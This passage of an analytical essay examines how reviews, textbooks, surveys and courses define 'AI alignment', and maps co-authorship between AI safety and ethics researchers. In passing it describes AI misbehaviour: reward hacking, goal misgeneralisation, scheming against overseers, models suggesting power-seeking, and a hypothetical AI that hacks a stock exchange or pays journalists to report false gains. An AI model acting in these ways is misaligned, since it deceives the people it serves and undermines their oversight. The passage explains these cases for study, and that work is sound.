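| Social and sociodemographic | 32 | 11% |
| Personalisation | 31 | 11% |
| Moral and ethical | 26 | 9% |
| Factuality and faithfulness | 22 | 8% |
| Bias and fairness | 19 | 7% |
| Value | 15 | 5% |
| Eight smaller categories, including toxicity and humour | 42 | 15% |

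The most common label was "underspecified", which the students used when an abstract did not make clear what the paper was trying to align. The 25% figure covers only abstracts, and the full text of some of these papers presumably makes this clear. But the corpus contains only papers with a social focus, whose authors have more reason than most to spell out what they want. Dönmez and Falenska do not report how well the students agreed on these particular labels.

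Excluding the underspecified papers, the table has 282 labels. These describe topics, so they are a poor measure of disagreement about definitions. Counting different labels as different definitions would give only 11% agreement on the pair count applied earlier to the six founding definitions, even though someone who studies toxicity and someone who studies personalisation could accept the same definition of alignment and be working on different parts of the problem. The table shows that researchers use "alignment" for many different projects, and that for a quarter of the papers the abstract does not identify the project.

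The result also depends on how the papers are sorted. Dönmez and Falenska also used software to group the 281 papers by the words in their abstracts. The software put 32 papers in a group about safety, while the students gave 62 papers that label. It put 28 in a group about values, compared with the students' 15. Part of the gap arises because the software put each paper in only one group, but Dönmez and Falenska also attribute such mismatches to missing key terms and to authors using the same word in different senses.

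They then read a selection of papers closely, including all 66 that the software had grouped under values, morality or culture. They found that papers often leave five things unclear:

- what behaviour the authors want from the system
- which normative concept they are invoking, such as values, norms or moral judgements
- how they turn that concept into a way of training or testing a model
- which population's judgements count, and why
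- how far the conclusions apply beyond the data

Dönmez and Falenska do not count how many papers leave each of the five points open, though the students' label gives a rough figure for the first. Three of the points correspond closely to the details a consensus would depend on. The normative concept is the target, the population is the principal, and the step from concept to training or testing is operationalisation. The object is less of an issue here because nearly all these papers are about a language model's behaviour.

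Some of the papers define "values" well, using a theory from social science, such as the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and compare a model's answers on a standard questionnaire with people's. In others, "values" means people's ratings of chatbot responses, patterns in a model's internal activity, or a ranked list of rules. Two papers on "value alignment" may therefore share neither a definition of values nor a way to test for them.

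### Aligning people to AI

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, covered more fields, including machine learning, language processing and human-computer interaction. They started with 34,213 publications, mostly dating from January 2019 to January 2024, and selected 411. Thirteen researchers from several disciplines coded the selected papers, using codes they developed through repeated discussion, so the result depends less on one person's reading than McKinlay and colleagues' does.

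Shen and colleagues also complain that researchers switch between intentions, preferences, instructions and values without explaining the difference. They set out six goals of alignment, from instructions to values, but the list is Gabriel's from 2020 with slightly different names and wasn't derived from the 411 papers they reviewed. Their table describes each goal and its risks, but not how many papers pursue it. They choose values as the proper goal because they accept Gabriel's argument, not because most papers choose them. Their six goals are therefore not evidence of how the field divides.

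Shen and colleagues relied more on the corpus when they examined values. They compared the values that the papers studied with an extended version of Schwartz's list, and found that some, such as loyalty and protecting the environment, did not appear in any of the papers. So even researchers who agree that AI should match human values may have only some of those values in mind. Shen and colleagues also considered only what AI models produce and left out their internal workings. Christiano's and Russell's definitions concern a system's motives or its utility function, which reviewers working within this scope can detect only through their effects on output.

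"Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment" ends by redefining alignment, as McKinlay and colleagues do. It argues that most research treats alignment as a one-way process, in which people stay as they are and the machine must match them. Its "bidirectional" alignment has two connected parts: the familiar one of aligning AI to humans, and aligning humans to AI. The second part covers research on how people's thinking and behaviour adapt to AI, and on how to help them understand, criticise and work with it.

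They include the second part for two main reasons. First, many risks only appear once people use a system. In one study, explanations that AI developers considered effective did not help people find the AI's errors. Second, using AI changes what people want from it. In another study, people who wrote with an AI assistant changed how they saw their writing and how they went about it, which created new requirements for the next assistant.

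These are good reasons to study people as well as machines, but whether both kinds of study should have the same name is a separate question. If the video site taught its visitors to notice when it was exploiting them, this would count as progress in bidirectional alignment, but the recommender would be no better aligned on Russell's definition, because its objective would be just as bad. People can also adapt to a technology by giving up. Visitors who stop expecting to control how they spend their evenings have, in a sense, aligned themselves with the recommender. The term "bidirectional alignment" doesn't exclude this, though Shen and colleagues clearly don't intend it, since they want people to remain able to criticise AI.

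### Preferences in place of values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, tried to find out from influential papers what researchers mean by "values" when they say that AI should match human values. They began with four heavily cited papers on training AI with human feedback, including the InstructGPT paper, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by number of citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two team members read each paper and answered the same thirteen questions about it.

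They report that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values. They had assumed that papers on value alignment would engage with human values, and added a question about whether each paper defined those values only after a first round of reading surprised them. They report that 82% of papers use preferences as a stand-in for values, usually by asking people or another AI model to choose the better of two responses. Only 9% base values on principles. Most papers (91%) do not identify any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

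These percentages are less exact than they look. On whether a paper defines values, the two readers agreed 75% of the time. But if 79% of all answers are "no", two people answering at random in those proportions would already agree on 0.79² + 0.21², or about 67%, of papers. The improvement over chance is

(0.751 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.25

which matches the Krippendorff's alpha that Smart and colleagues report for this question. It is far below the 0.667 needed even for tentative conclusions, and none of their other questions does better than 0.43. They describe their overall agreement as high, at around 85%, although the figures in their own table average 70%.

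Alpha can be low even when readers mostly agree, if nearly all their answers are the same. If the 79% is an average over all the readers' answers, both readers found a definition or description of values in roughly 9% of the papers, one reader did in about 25%, and neither did in the other two thirds. Most of these papers probably leave values undefined, but the share could be 67% or 90%, depending on how generously the reader judges them. Smart and colleagues don't claim that their survey is objective, and they point out that their annotators, who are also the authors, are not interchangeable.

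The finding about preferences has a different problem, which is the choice of papers. One of the four starting papers is called *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and the other three train language models on people's judgements of which response is better, so papers that cite them will tend to work with preferences. Smart and colleagues accept a similar point about their finding that 87% of the papers use utility maximisation, since maximising a score is built into this way of training. Their 82% figure for preferences therefore describes one prominent line of research, and would probably be lower in a sample of philosophy papers or of the work on norms that McKinlay and colleagues describe.

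A paper can leave "values" undefined and still define alignment clearly. The InstructGPT paper says that its method aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mainly OpenAI's labellers and researchers, and not to broader human values. A later OpenAI paper says it does not need to solve the philosophical problem of human values, because it assumes that researchers can align a very capable AI researcher well enough to avoid catastrophe without solving it. Leike and colleagues described their approach as independent of any particular ethical theory. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the InstructGPT paper recognises the difficulty of treating preference data as representative, but they quote the other two papers as evidence that authors assume human values are universal. Those authors may equally have chosen a different target, or wanted a method that would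 work for any target, and so had no need to define values.

### No one seems to have asked

No survey appears to have asked researchers directly what they mean by "alignment". The reviews are based only on what authors wrote in papers that were usually not mainly about defining the term. An abstract is only a couple of hundred words long, so an author who doesn't define alignment there may still have a precise definition in mind.

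We cannot determine from the reviews why the 69 papers labeled "underspecified" are vague about alignment. A small poll would help, asking the researchers who wrote them what they were aligning, to what and for whom. If their answers were precise and similar, the problem would be the writing. If they were precise but different, the vague wording would be hiding a disagreement. If many researchers had no answer, or said the question did not matter for their work, it would be a mistake to count them on either side of a dispute over definitions.

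### The reviews together

| Review | Papers coded | Period | Can it show how many papers lack a definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinlay and colleagues | 172, of which 85 in full | Up to November 2023 | No, since papers had to attempt a definition to be included |
| Dönmez and Falenska | 281 | 2022 to August 2025 | Only for the desired behaviour, and only in abstracts |
| Shen and colleagues | 411 | January 2019 to January 2024 | Not from the six goals, which came from Gabriel |
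| Smart and colleagues | 94 | 2016 to 2024 | Roughly, but for "values" and not for "alignment" |

The reviews suggest that researchers agree on the gloss. McKinlay and colleagues report this explicitly, and all four teams introduce the subject by saying, in compatible terms, that AI should act in line with people's values, desires, goals or preferences, or in ways that society finds desirable. Some of this agreement comes from selection, because a reviewer who decides which papers are "about alignment" will exclude those that use the word very differently. But the papers come from several fields, and none of the four teams reports a group of AI researchers who reject the gloss, so the consensus is probably real, although accepting the gloss commits a researcher to little.

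All four review teams complain that authors conflate different targets, and three find that papers seldom make clear whose values count. The teams are unlikely to have all seen this by accident, because they reviewed such different collections of papers. But their judgments were not entirely independent. All four cite Gabriel's 2020 article, and its readers are likely to notice when an author conflates targets. The reviews report much less about the object of alignment, mainly because two of them consider only what AI systems do or produce.

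The reviews mostly document papers that don't define alignment. Two authors who give no definition may agree completely, differ without knowing it, or be using the word as what Kirk and colleagues called an "empty signifier" in 2023. Only McKinlay and colleagues compare definitions of alignment and show that they differ, using a handful of examples. Nobody has taken a representative sample of papers, recorded each definition and counted how many name the same object, target and principal.

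McKinlay's and Shen's teams reviewed different collections of papers, and both decided that alignment should be an ongoing process in which people and machines respond to each other. But both also say that existing research neglects this, so their shared view differs from that of the papers they reviewed, and for now they have added two definitions to the existing ones.

There is even less evidence about change over time. McKinlay and colleagues counted a paper towards a theme if at least 10% of its coded passages belonged to that theme, and found that the mix of themes stayed broadly the same from year to year. Thresholds between 5% and 20% gave similar results. This shows that researchers kept discussing the same topics, but their definitions could still have moved closer together or further apart. Dönmez and Falenska, like Smart and colleagues, report their results for all years combined.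 Readers also can't infer a trend by comparing earlier reviews with later ones, because their search terms and research questions differed.

Dönmez and Falenska have published their list of 281 papers and the code that produced it. To test properly whether academia is settling on one definition of alignment, two or three coders could extract the definition from each paper that has one and compare those from 2022 with those from 2025.

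## What textbooks, survey papers and reference works teach

Many of the papers in those reviews never define alignment, but textbooks can hardly avoid defining it because their readers are new to the subject. However, textbooks tend to lag behind research and may present their authors' own programme as the field's settled view, and the best-known AI textbook does both.

### Russell and Norvig's fourth edition

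The third edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, from 2009, mentioned the risk that AI might threaten humanity's existence. In the fourth edition (2020), Russell and Norvig bring up alignment in the first chapter and explain the problem in their own voice instead of only reporting scholars' views.

They call it the "value alignment problem" and define it as achieving agreement between "our true preferences and the objective we put into the machine". They add that the values or objectives in the machine must be aligned with "those of the human". The second wording replaces preferences with values or objectives, and "our" with "the human". These changes make no difference when one person has one robot, but the click-maximising video site has an owner and many visitors, and the definition does not specify which of them is "the human".

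The definition is part of Russell and Norvig's criticism of what they call the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a complete objective and the machine pursues it. Chess comes with an objective, but people have to choose one for driving. A car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage, and it is hard to say in advance how much risk, or how much annoyance to other drivers, a journey is worth. Even the objective in chess is unsafe if the machine can think beyond the board, because it might try to win by blackmailing its opponent or bribing the audience to rustle during the opponent's thinking time.

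Their remedy is to replace fixed objectives with machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining unsure what those are, which gives the machines a reason to ask permission and accept correction. The book's chapter 16 shows that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. For example, suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets her decide, and she knows what she wants, she will stop it only if the action would be bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. A robot that was certain the action was worth 10 would expect 10 either way, so it would gain nothing by letting her decide.

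Russell had been arguing for this programme since 2014. He and Norvig admit that almost all the technical material in the fourth edition still belongs to the standard model, because almost all AI research did. The edition is therefore better evidence of what Russell wanted the field to accept than of what the field had accepted by 2020.

The definition is also dated. It fits a machine whose designer writes down an objective, but a language model learns most of its behaviour from large amounts of text and from people's judgements of its answers, so it is less clear which objective to compare with our preferences.

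### Alignment as a stage of training

Xiao and Zhu's (2026) textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models*, covers the kind of system that Russell and Norvig's definition fits badly. It defines alignment as guiding language models to behave in ways that "accord with human values and goals". This definition is about the model's behaviour, and it treats alignment as something developers do to the model. The preface lists alignment alongside fine-tuning and prompting as things people do with a model after its initial training.

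A language model is first trained to predict text, which is called pre-training. Developers then usually align it in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on instructions paired with good responses to make those responses more probable. In the other step, learning from human feedback, the model gives several answers to the same request and people compare them.

Xiao and Zhu illustrate this with a user who asks how to live in a more environmentally friendly way. The model suggests switching to an electric car or a bicycle, owning fewer things, going off-grid, or buying local food. Annotators rank the car or bicycle first, then local food, then fewer possessions, with going off-grid last. Developers use rankings like this to train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score, R. For every pair in which the annotators preferred answer a to answer b, training reduces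 the quantity

loss = −log sigmoid(R(a) − R(b))

where the sigmoid function converts any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores that answer 2 points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the scores the other way. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

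This calculation uses only the order in which some people ranked some answers, and nothing in it corresponds to a value. If the annotators had all preferred going off-grid, the same procedure would have produced a different model that was just as well aligned by the procedure's own standard. Xiao and Zhu acknowledge that human values are diverse and shifting, and that it can be hard to describe what people want until they see the model's response. But the main headings in the chapter on alignment refer to "instruction alignment" and "human preference alignment". A student who began with values and goals ends up learning methods for matching instructions and preferences, which are two more of the targets that Gabriel distinguished.

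BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, uses training on human ratings as an example of how a model becomes misaligned. Its introductory course text explains that people tend to give high ratings to answers that sound correct, whether or not they are. A company that wants truthful answers and trains a model on such ratings may get convincing falsehoods, complete with invented citations. Xiao and Zhu also want models to be truthful, and their textbook doesn't contradict the course on the facts. But it presents human feedback as a way to align a model, while the course explains how that feedback can leave a model pursuing the wrong goal.

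*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that language models often suggested seeking power and that training on human feedback strengthened the tendency. In that respect, the alignment stage made the models less aligned, a result nobody could state if "alignment" meant only the training stage. The evidence covers what the models wrote in response to prompts, not anything they did, and the models are now old.

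The two senses also require different evidence. Someone could check whether developers aligned a model in Xiao and Zhu's sense by reading the company's training records. They would have to investigate what the model is trying to do to check whether it is aligned in BlueDot's sense, and the training records might mislead them.

### What Ji and colleagues mean by "human intentions and values"

Ji and colleagues' survey, which *ACM Computing Surveys* has since published, is meant to be comprehensive and suitable for beginners, and it covers far more than training. It opens with the familiar definition that alignment aims to make AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values".

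Ji and colleagues define alignment in terms of human intentions and values, and credit the definition to Leike and colleagues' 2018 paper. But that paper's question, which Ji and colleagues quote a few pages later, mentions only the user's intentions. The founding definitions differed on whose intentions count and whether values are included, so the citation makes this definition look better established than it was.

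The survey by Ji and colleagues is also inconsistent about what is being aligned. Its short definition concerns how systems behave, but elsewhere it describes alignment as making sure that a system's objectives match human intentions and values. A footnote partly reconciles the two by using "behaviour" broadly enough to include a system's internal reasoning, but that footnote is attached to a discussion of feedback, not to the definition.

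They are just as imprecise about what AI should be aligned with. They report that Gabriel divides intentions into categories such as instructions, expressed intentions and revealed preferences, but Gabriel presented these as competing targets for alignment. Treating revealed preferences as a kind of intention would undercut Gabriel's warning about addiction, because a machine that learned from someone's addiction would then be following that person's intentions.

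Ji and colleagues then set out four objectives under the acronym RICE:

- Robustness: the system works reliably in unfamiliar situations and when people try to make it fail.
- Interpretability: people can understand how it reasons.
- Controllability: people can direct it, correct it and stop it.
- Ethicality: it respects moral standards and social norms.

It is unclear whether these four are part of what alignment means. Ji and colleagues call them characteristics that an aligned system should possess, but shortly afterwards call them intermediate objectives in the service of alignment. Suppose a chatbot always tries to do what people want, but nobody can work out how it reasons. If interpretability is part of being aligned, the chatbot falls short. If interpretability is only a means to alignment, or a way of checking for it, the chatbot may be perfectly aligned even though nobody can confirm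 it, as Christiano's definition also implies.

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* treats alignment as a very broad subject. It divides alignment into "forward alignment", which is training, and "backward alignment", which is testing the trained system, governing its use and revising the requirements for the next round. Government regulation therefore counts as part of alignment. The survey excludes some things, such as harm from misuse or negligence, but also covers topics that fall "right on the boundary of alignment". It states that no definition of the term is universally accepted.

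Ji and colleagues use "value alignment" more narrowly than Russell and Norvig's textbook does. They mean the moral part of alignment, which excludes morally neutral wishes such as wanting a machine to finish a task. In the textbook, the value alignment problem covers preferences of every kind, including how gently a car should brake. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some authors use the term for alignment in general.

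### Agreement or copying?

In July 2024, Ji, Qiu, Chen and Yang repeated the survey's definition in a Chinese-language conference paper, *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*. All four had worked on the survey, so the two texts are not independent judgements.

*AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, relies on Ji and colleagues for how computer scientists use "alignment" and adopts their four-part scheme, RICE. So at least some other researchers have accepted their account. RICE counts robustness as part of alignment, but the survey also describes a rival classification by Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), who treat robustness as a safety problem separate from alignment with human values.

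*Alignment*, an undated entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed, Escobar and Casares in the handbook of TAILOR, a European research network on trustworthy AI, gives nearly the same definition. It describes the goal of alignment as AI systems "aligned with human intentions and values". The entry's short bibliography does not include Ji and colleagues or Leike and colleagues, so Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues may well have arrived at the wording independently. But they take most of their discussion from Gabriel's 2020 article, which Ji and colleagues also cite. Anyone summarizing Gabriel's list in a single phrase could easily have written "intentions and values".

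The four texts that use the same short definition, or acknowledge drawing on it, therefore trace back to at most two sources, and Gabriel is common to both. OpenAI may be another source of the wording. BlueDot quotes an OpenAI statement that it wants advanced AI to be aligned with human values and follow human intent.

Researchers could test for copying more thoroughly by looking for shared mistakes, as scholars do to trace which medieval manuscript a scribe copied. A paper that credits "human intentions and values" to Leike and colleagues has probably taken the phrase from Ji's survey or from something that cites it, because the phrase does not match the question in Leike's paper. A paper that uses the phrase but credits someone else, or nobody, is more likely to be independent of the survey. Counting both kinds of paper by year would show how much of the phrase's spread is due to Ji's survey.

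Copying a definition still shows that the author finds it acceptable, or at least not worth arguing with. But neither Ji's team nor the TAILOR entry presents the definition as a consensus. After giving it, the TAILOR entry states that there is no consensus on what alignment means, lists Gabriel's six interpretations and concludes that none of them fully captures what alignment should be.

### Ten definitions in one course

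BlueDot's course defines alignment as making AI systems "try to do what their creators intend them to do", which is close to Christiano's definition. It assigns other parts of making AI go well to separate fields: moral philosophy (working out which intentions would be good), governance (deterring people from building or using AI harmfully) and resilience (preparing the rest of society to cope when something goes wrong). A law requiring audits therefore counts as governance in BlueDot's course but as part of alignment in Ji's survey.

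BlueDot Impact warns that the borders between alignment, governance and resilience are rough. If someone talks a chatbot into breaking its rules, that is a failure of alignment, because the chatbot's creators meant it to follow them. It is also a failure of governance, because nothing deterred the person, and perhaps of resilience, because the damage could have been limited. BlueDot also warns its students that there is no strict consensus on terms, because the field is new and unusually broad, and because AI researchers all have an incentive to describe their work as good for society, which encourages them to stretch any word that sounds good. That incentive would exist even if everyone had once agreed on a definition, so the meaning of "alignment" might drift further as the word becomes more respected.

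The course text then lists ten other popular definitions, four from companies and six from individual researchers. They can be sorted by target:

| Target | Whose definition | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Human values, alone or with goals, interests or intent | Richard Ngo, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, IBM | 4 |
| What someone intends or wants | Jan Leike, Paul Christiano | 2 |
| Having no dangerous aims | Ryan Greenblatt, Holden Karnofsky | 2 |
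| Any specific goal | Nate Soares | 1 |
| Being safe, reliable and steerable | Anthropic | 1 |

Of the 45 possible pairs among these ten definitions, 8 agree, or 18%, by the same count applied earlier to the six founding definitions. Combining intentions and values into one category, as the gloss does, raises this to 16 pairs, or 36%. The figure can't go much higher, because four of the ten definitions don't mention human intentions or values. Greenblatt wants to ensure that models aren't "scheming", or secretly working against the people in charge of them. Karnofsky wants powerful systems that don't aim to bring down civilisation. A model that ignored every request and did nothing would satisfy both without doing what anybody wanted. Soares asks how to direct a powerful system towards a specific goal, and that goal could be a terrible one.

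This is the clearest sign in any of these texts that the gloss itself is not universal. But the list is not a fair sample, because BlueDot chose definitions that differ from its own. BlueDot also notes that Greenblatt was writing about a specific context. Some of the other definitions may describe the part of the problem their authors find most urgent rather than the meaning of the word. Soares's 2014 definition required the goals to be beneficial, and he may have left that requirement for a later stage.

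Three of the four companies mention human values, but only one of the six researchers, Ngo, does. Perhaps companies prefer a phrase nobody will object to because they write for customers and governments as well as specialists. If so, defining alignment in terms of human values will look more popular in a sample of institutional websites than in a sample of technical writing, and a study of the field should analyze the two separately.

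### A shared account of how alignment fails

The texts agree more on how alignment goes wrong. BlueDot explains it with three goals. A person has a true goal, such as making a company valuable, and gives the AI a proxy for it, such as raising the share price. In training, the AI may learn a third goal, such as getting journalists to write that the share price is rising. If the AI hacks the stock exchange to push the price up, it has done what it was told, and the fault lies in the proxy. Specialists call this outer misalignment. If it hires journalists to report a rise that never happened, it has not achieved even the proxy, which they call inner misalignment.

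TechTarget's *AI alignment*, an undated glossary entry for business readers, has almost the same three-part scheme, with "intended", "specified" and "emergent" goals. It goes on to discuss aligning these goals, although it defines the field as the effort to make AI systems "achieve desired outcomes", which sounds like outcome alignment. Russell and Norvig's definition covers only the gap between true preferences and the objective a designer writes down.

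Ji and colleagues avoid the terms inner and outer alignment because critics have found them ambiguous. They distinguish between reward hacking, in which an AI exploits a badly chosen reward, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns the wrong goal even from a well-chosen reward. This is roughly the same division, and as BlueDot also found, some failures fit either description. A chatbot that gives a detailed but harmful answer may have learned the wrong goal, or its raters may have rewarded detail.

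Researchers who share this account can work together without agreeing on a definition of alignment. But the account assumes that somebody has a true goal, and it doesn't specify who.

### How far the texts converge

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, is one of the most thorough glossaries of AI terms, but its appendices don't define "alignment". It collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI, including about twenty for "artificial general intelligence". Maas mostly leaves out terms for desirable kinds of AI, such as "aligned AI" and "trustworthy AI", because only some of them were coined with especially advanced systems in mind, and he recommends reviewing them separately. He does list the feasibility of solving alignment among the facts that governance depends on. He also quotes a definition of AI governance that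 is about aligning the development and deployment of AI with broadly agreeable human values, but it concerns what people and companies do, not the machine's own goals.

| Work | Year | Audience | Short definition | Object | Target | Principal | Does it admit disagreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, 4th edition | 2020 | AI students | Agreement between our preferences and the machine's objective | The machine's objective | True preferences, also "values or objectives" | "Us", or "the human" | About preferences, which may be inconsistent |
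| Maas | 2023 | Governance researchers and policymakers | None | – | – | – | About many neighbouring terms |
| Ji and colleagues | 2024 | Researchers and beginners | Behaviour in line with human intentions and values | Behaviour, elsewhere objectives | Intentions and values | Anyone from one person to humanity | Yes |
| *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* | 2024 | Researchers | Relies on Ji and colleagues | AI models | Human values, under "ethics" | Open | About what belongs to alignment |
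| BlueDot Impact | 2024 or later | Course participants | Making AI try to do what its creators intend | What the system tries to do | Intentions | The creators | Yes, with ten alternatives |
| Xiao and Zhu | 2026 | Readers new to language models | Guiding models to accord with human values and goals | A language model's behaviour | Values and goals, in practice instructions and preferences | "Humans", in practice annotators | About values, which differ and change |
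| *Alignment* (TAILOR) | Undated | Readers interested in trustworthy AI | AI aligned with human intentions and values | AI systems | Intentions and values | Individuals or groups | Yes |
| TechTarget | Undated | Business readers | AI that achieves desired outcomes | Outcomes, then goals | What the operator intends or desires | The human operator | Not in its definition |

The texts all use the word "alignment", though Russell and Norvig use "value alignment" for the whole problem. They also largely agree on what it means. All six works in the table that give their own definition refer to something people want, intend or value. The main exceptions are the four definitions in BlueDot's list that don't mention this.

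The eight works agree much less on the details. Only Ji's survey and the TAILOR entry name the same target, and they may not be independent of each other. Only BlueDot and TechTarget specify which people a system should be aligned with, and one names its creators while the other names its operators, who may be different people. The thing to be aligned ranges from an explicit objective to a language model's answers, partly because the works discuss different kinds of AI system. The works also can't show whether definitions are converging over time, because they were written for different readers and only Russell and Norvig's textbook is compared across editions. That comparison shows only that the topic moved to the front of the book.

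The texts agree more on some cases, such as an assistant that helps a man defraud his elderly neighbour. Ji and colleagues would count it as misaligned, since they write that an aligned language model ought to refuse harmful requests. Xiao and Zhu presumably would too, since they expect a responsible model to refuse to give instructions for building a weapon. Under BlueDot's definition, the assistant is also misaligned if the company that built it meant it to refuse, as most companies now do.

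The definitions diverge if the fraudster trains the assistant himself. By BlueDot's definition, the assistant is then aligned, because it is trying to do what its creator intends, and the failure is one of governance. For Ji and colleagues it is still misaligned, because it lacks ethicality. Xiao and Zhu's definition also counts against it, but their training procedure would still work with the fraudster as the annotator.

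They also disagree about the video recommender. In a similar example from BlueDot, a social media company wants advertising profits and trains its system to maximise engagement. The system promotes clickbait and extremist content, advertisers leave, and BlueDot calls this misalignment because the company has lost money. If the advertisers had stayed, harm to users would not have counted as misalignment under BlueDot's definition. Ji and colleagues cite recommenders that shape their users' preferences as an early sign of manipulation, which they class as misaligned behaviour whether or not it makes money.

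## What citation and co-authorship patterns show

BlueDot's course and Ji's survey differ on whether a harmful but profitable recommender is aligned, and that disagreement could go unnoticed for years. Researchers who rarely write together or cite each other have little occasion to compare what they mean by a shared term, so each group may keep its own meaning. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, suggest something similar about AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers work on harms such as biased hiring software, while AI safety researchers worry mostly about losing control of much more powerful systems. The two communities grew out of different disciplines and have often had little real contact, which Bristow and colleagues think "can lead them to talk past one another".

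Contact and citations between researchers don't always predict whether their definitions match. Russell and MIRI discussed the word "alignment" and still meant different things by it. The TAILOR handbook doesn't cite Ji's survey but defines alignment in nearly the same way.

### Who writes papers with whom

The largest map so far is in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences: four on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics, safety or security. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". At least one keyword appeared in 11,831 papers. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify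 those papers by title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 it labelled as mainly about safety or ethics.

The researchers added the language model because the keywords matched too many irrelevant papers. In a test on 225 papers of known type, the keywords caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but with false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model did much better. Two people checked 120 of its decisions; one agreed with it on 109 and the other on 113. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but this seems to be raw agreement, uncorrected for chance, because they agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is exactly 0.925.

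Roytburg and Miller then used the keywords again to label the papers. They counted a paper as pure safety if all its matches came from the safety list (2,874 papers), pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list (2,959), and mixed otherwise (609). They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They left out everyone with only one paper in the collection, which cut the network from 20,690 people to 4,564.

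Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. It was 83.1% in the network of authors and 71.2% in a network of papers, where two papers are linked if they share an author. To test whether chance could explain these figures, they made two sets of a thousand scrambled networks. For the first set, they shuffled the authors' labels and kept the links. For the second, they rewired the links at random but kept the number of links each author had. In each set, fewer than 1% of the networks had homophily as high as the real figure.

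### The missing mixed authors

The 83.1% is hard to reconcile with another of Roytburg and Miller's figures. They describe it as showing that over four in five collaborations are between authors who focus exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network (51%) are mixed, meaning they don't focus exclusively on either.

Their own percentages show what must have happened. They report that 73.5% of the links of safety authors go to other safety authors, and that 68.2% of the links of ethics authors go to other ethics authors. If these are the only two groups, then for every link between the groups there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 links within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 links within ethics. Overall homophily is then

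(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

which is the published figure. The same sum reproduces the overall figure for the paper network, and for all the versions in which they removed the best-connected authors, to within rounding. So the calculation has no third group in it.

Roytburg and Miller must have put each mixed author in one camp or the other, presumably according to which keywords predominated, though they don't describe this step. If they had instead ignored every link that involves a mixed author, homophily would have been 100%. A pure safety author's papers all match safety keywords only, and a pure ethics author's papers all match ethics keywords only, so the two can't have written a paper together.

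The 83.1% therefore measures how often people who lean towards one field work with others who lean the same way, and many of these people have published in both vocabularies. Every link between the camps involves at least one such author. The 51% is a rough figure, because a single stray keyword is enough to class an author as mixed, and people who publish more have more chances to use one.

A homophily of 83.1% is still well above chance. Given the numbers of links above, about 51% would fall within a camp if authors ignored the division, so the real network is about two thirds of the way from chance to complete separation. The network of papers is less divided, with only 46.5% of the links from safety papers leading to other safety papers and most leading to ethics papers. Roytburg and Miller attribute this to a few people who write for both sides and so connect many papers.

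### How much of the split is built in

Some of the separation comes from the method. Co-authors get their labels partly from the papers they wrote together, which makes them look alike even if they don't prefer to work with people in their own field. Suppose two people write a safety paper together, and each also writes two papers with others, with the topic of each, safety or ethics, decided by a coin toss. Each person counts as a safety author unless both of their tosses come up "ethics", so the probability of that label is 3/4. The two then get the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5%. Neither kind of scrambled network would reveal this effect, because both break the connection between an author's label and the shared papers that produced it. A stricter test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recalculate the authors' labels.

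The safety list includes "AI alignment research", "value misalignment" and "goal misalignment", while the ethics list has no similar terms. The method therefore places a fairness researcher closer to the safety camp if she starts writing about value misalignment, whatever she means by the term. Because it sorts people partly by whether they use the language of alignment, it can't show that the two groups use that language differently.

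Researchers use "alignment" inconsistently when they name the groups. Bristow and colleagues use "Alignment", with a capital letter, as their label for the stereotype of the safety camp. Roytburg and Miller use "alignment" for the goal that both camps share, which they say the safety camp treats as a problem of control and the ethics camp as a problem of justice. That difference would matter a good deal to whether academia is settling on one definition, but it comes from their reading of the literature, not from the network.

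Two camps may also be too few. Bristow and colleagues point out that people within each stereotyped camp disagree, for example about whether openly released models will pose a serious risk or how soon AI could do most paid work. Dividing researchers by keywords would still put everyone in a camp on the same side. If four or five senses of "alignment" are in use, they may not match the division between safety and ethics.

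### The few who connect the camps

Roytburg and Miller's other main finding is that the connection between the fields is fragile. They write in the abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections, but the corresponding result in the body of the paper is about authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The 5% of authors with the most links, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of these chains.

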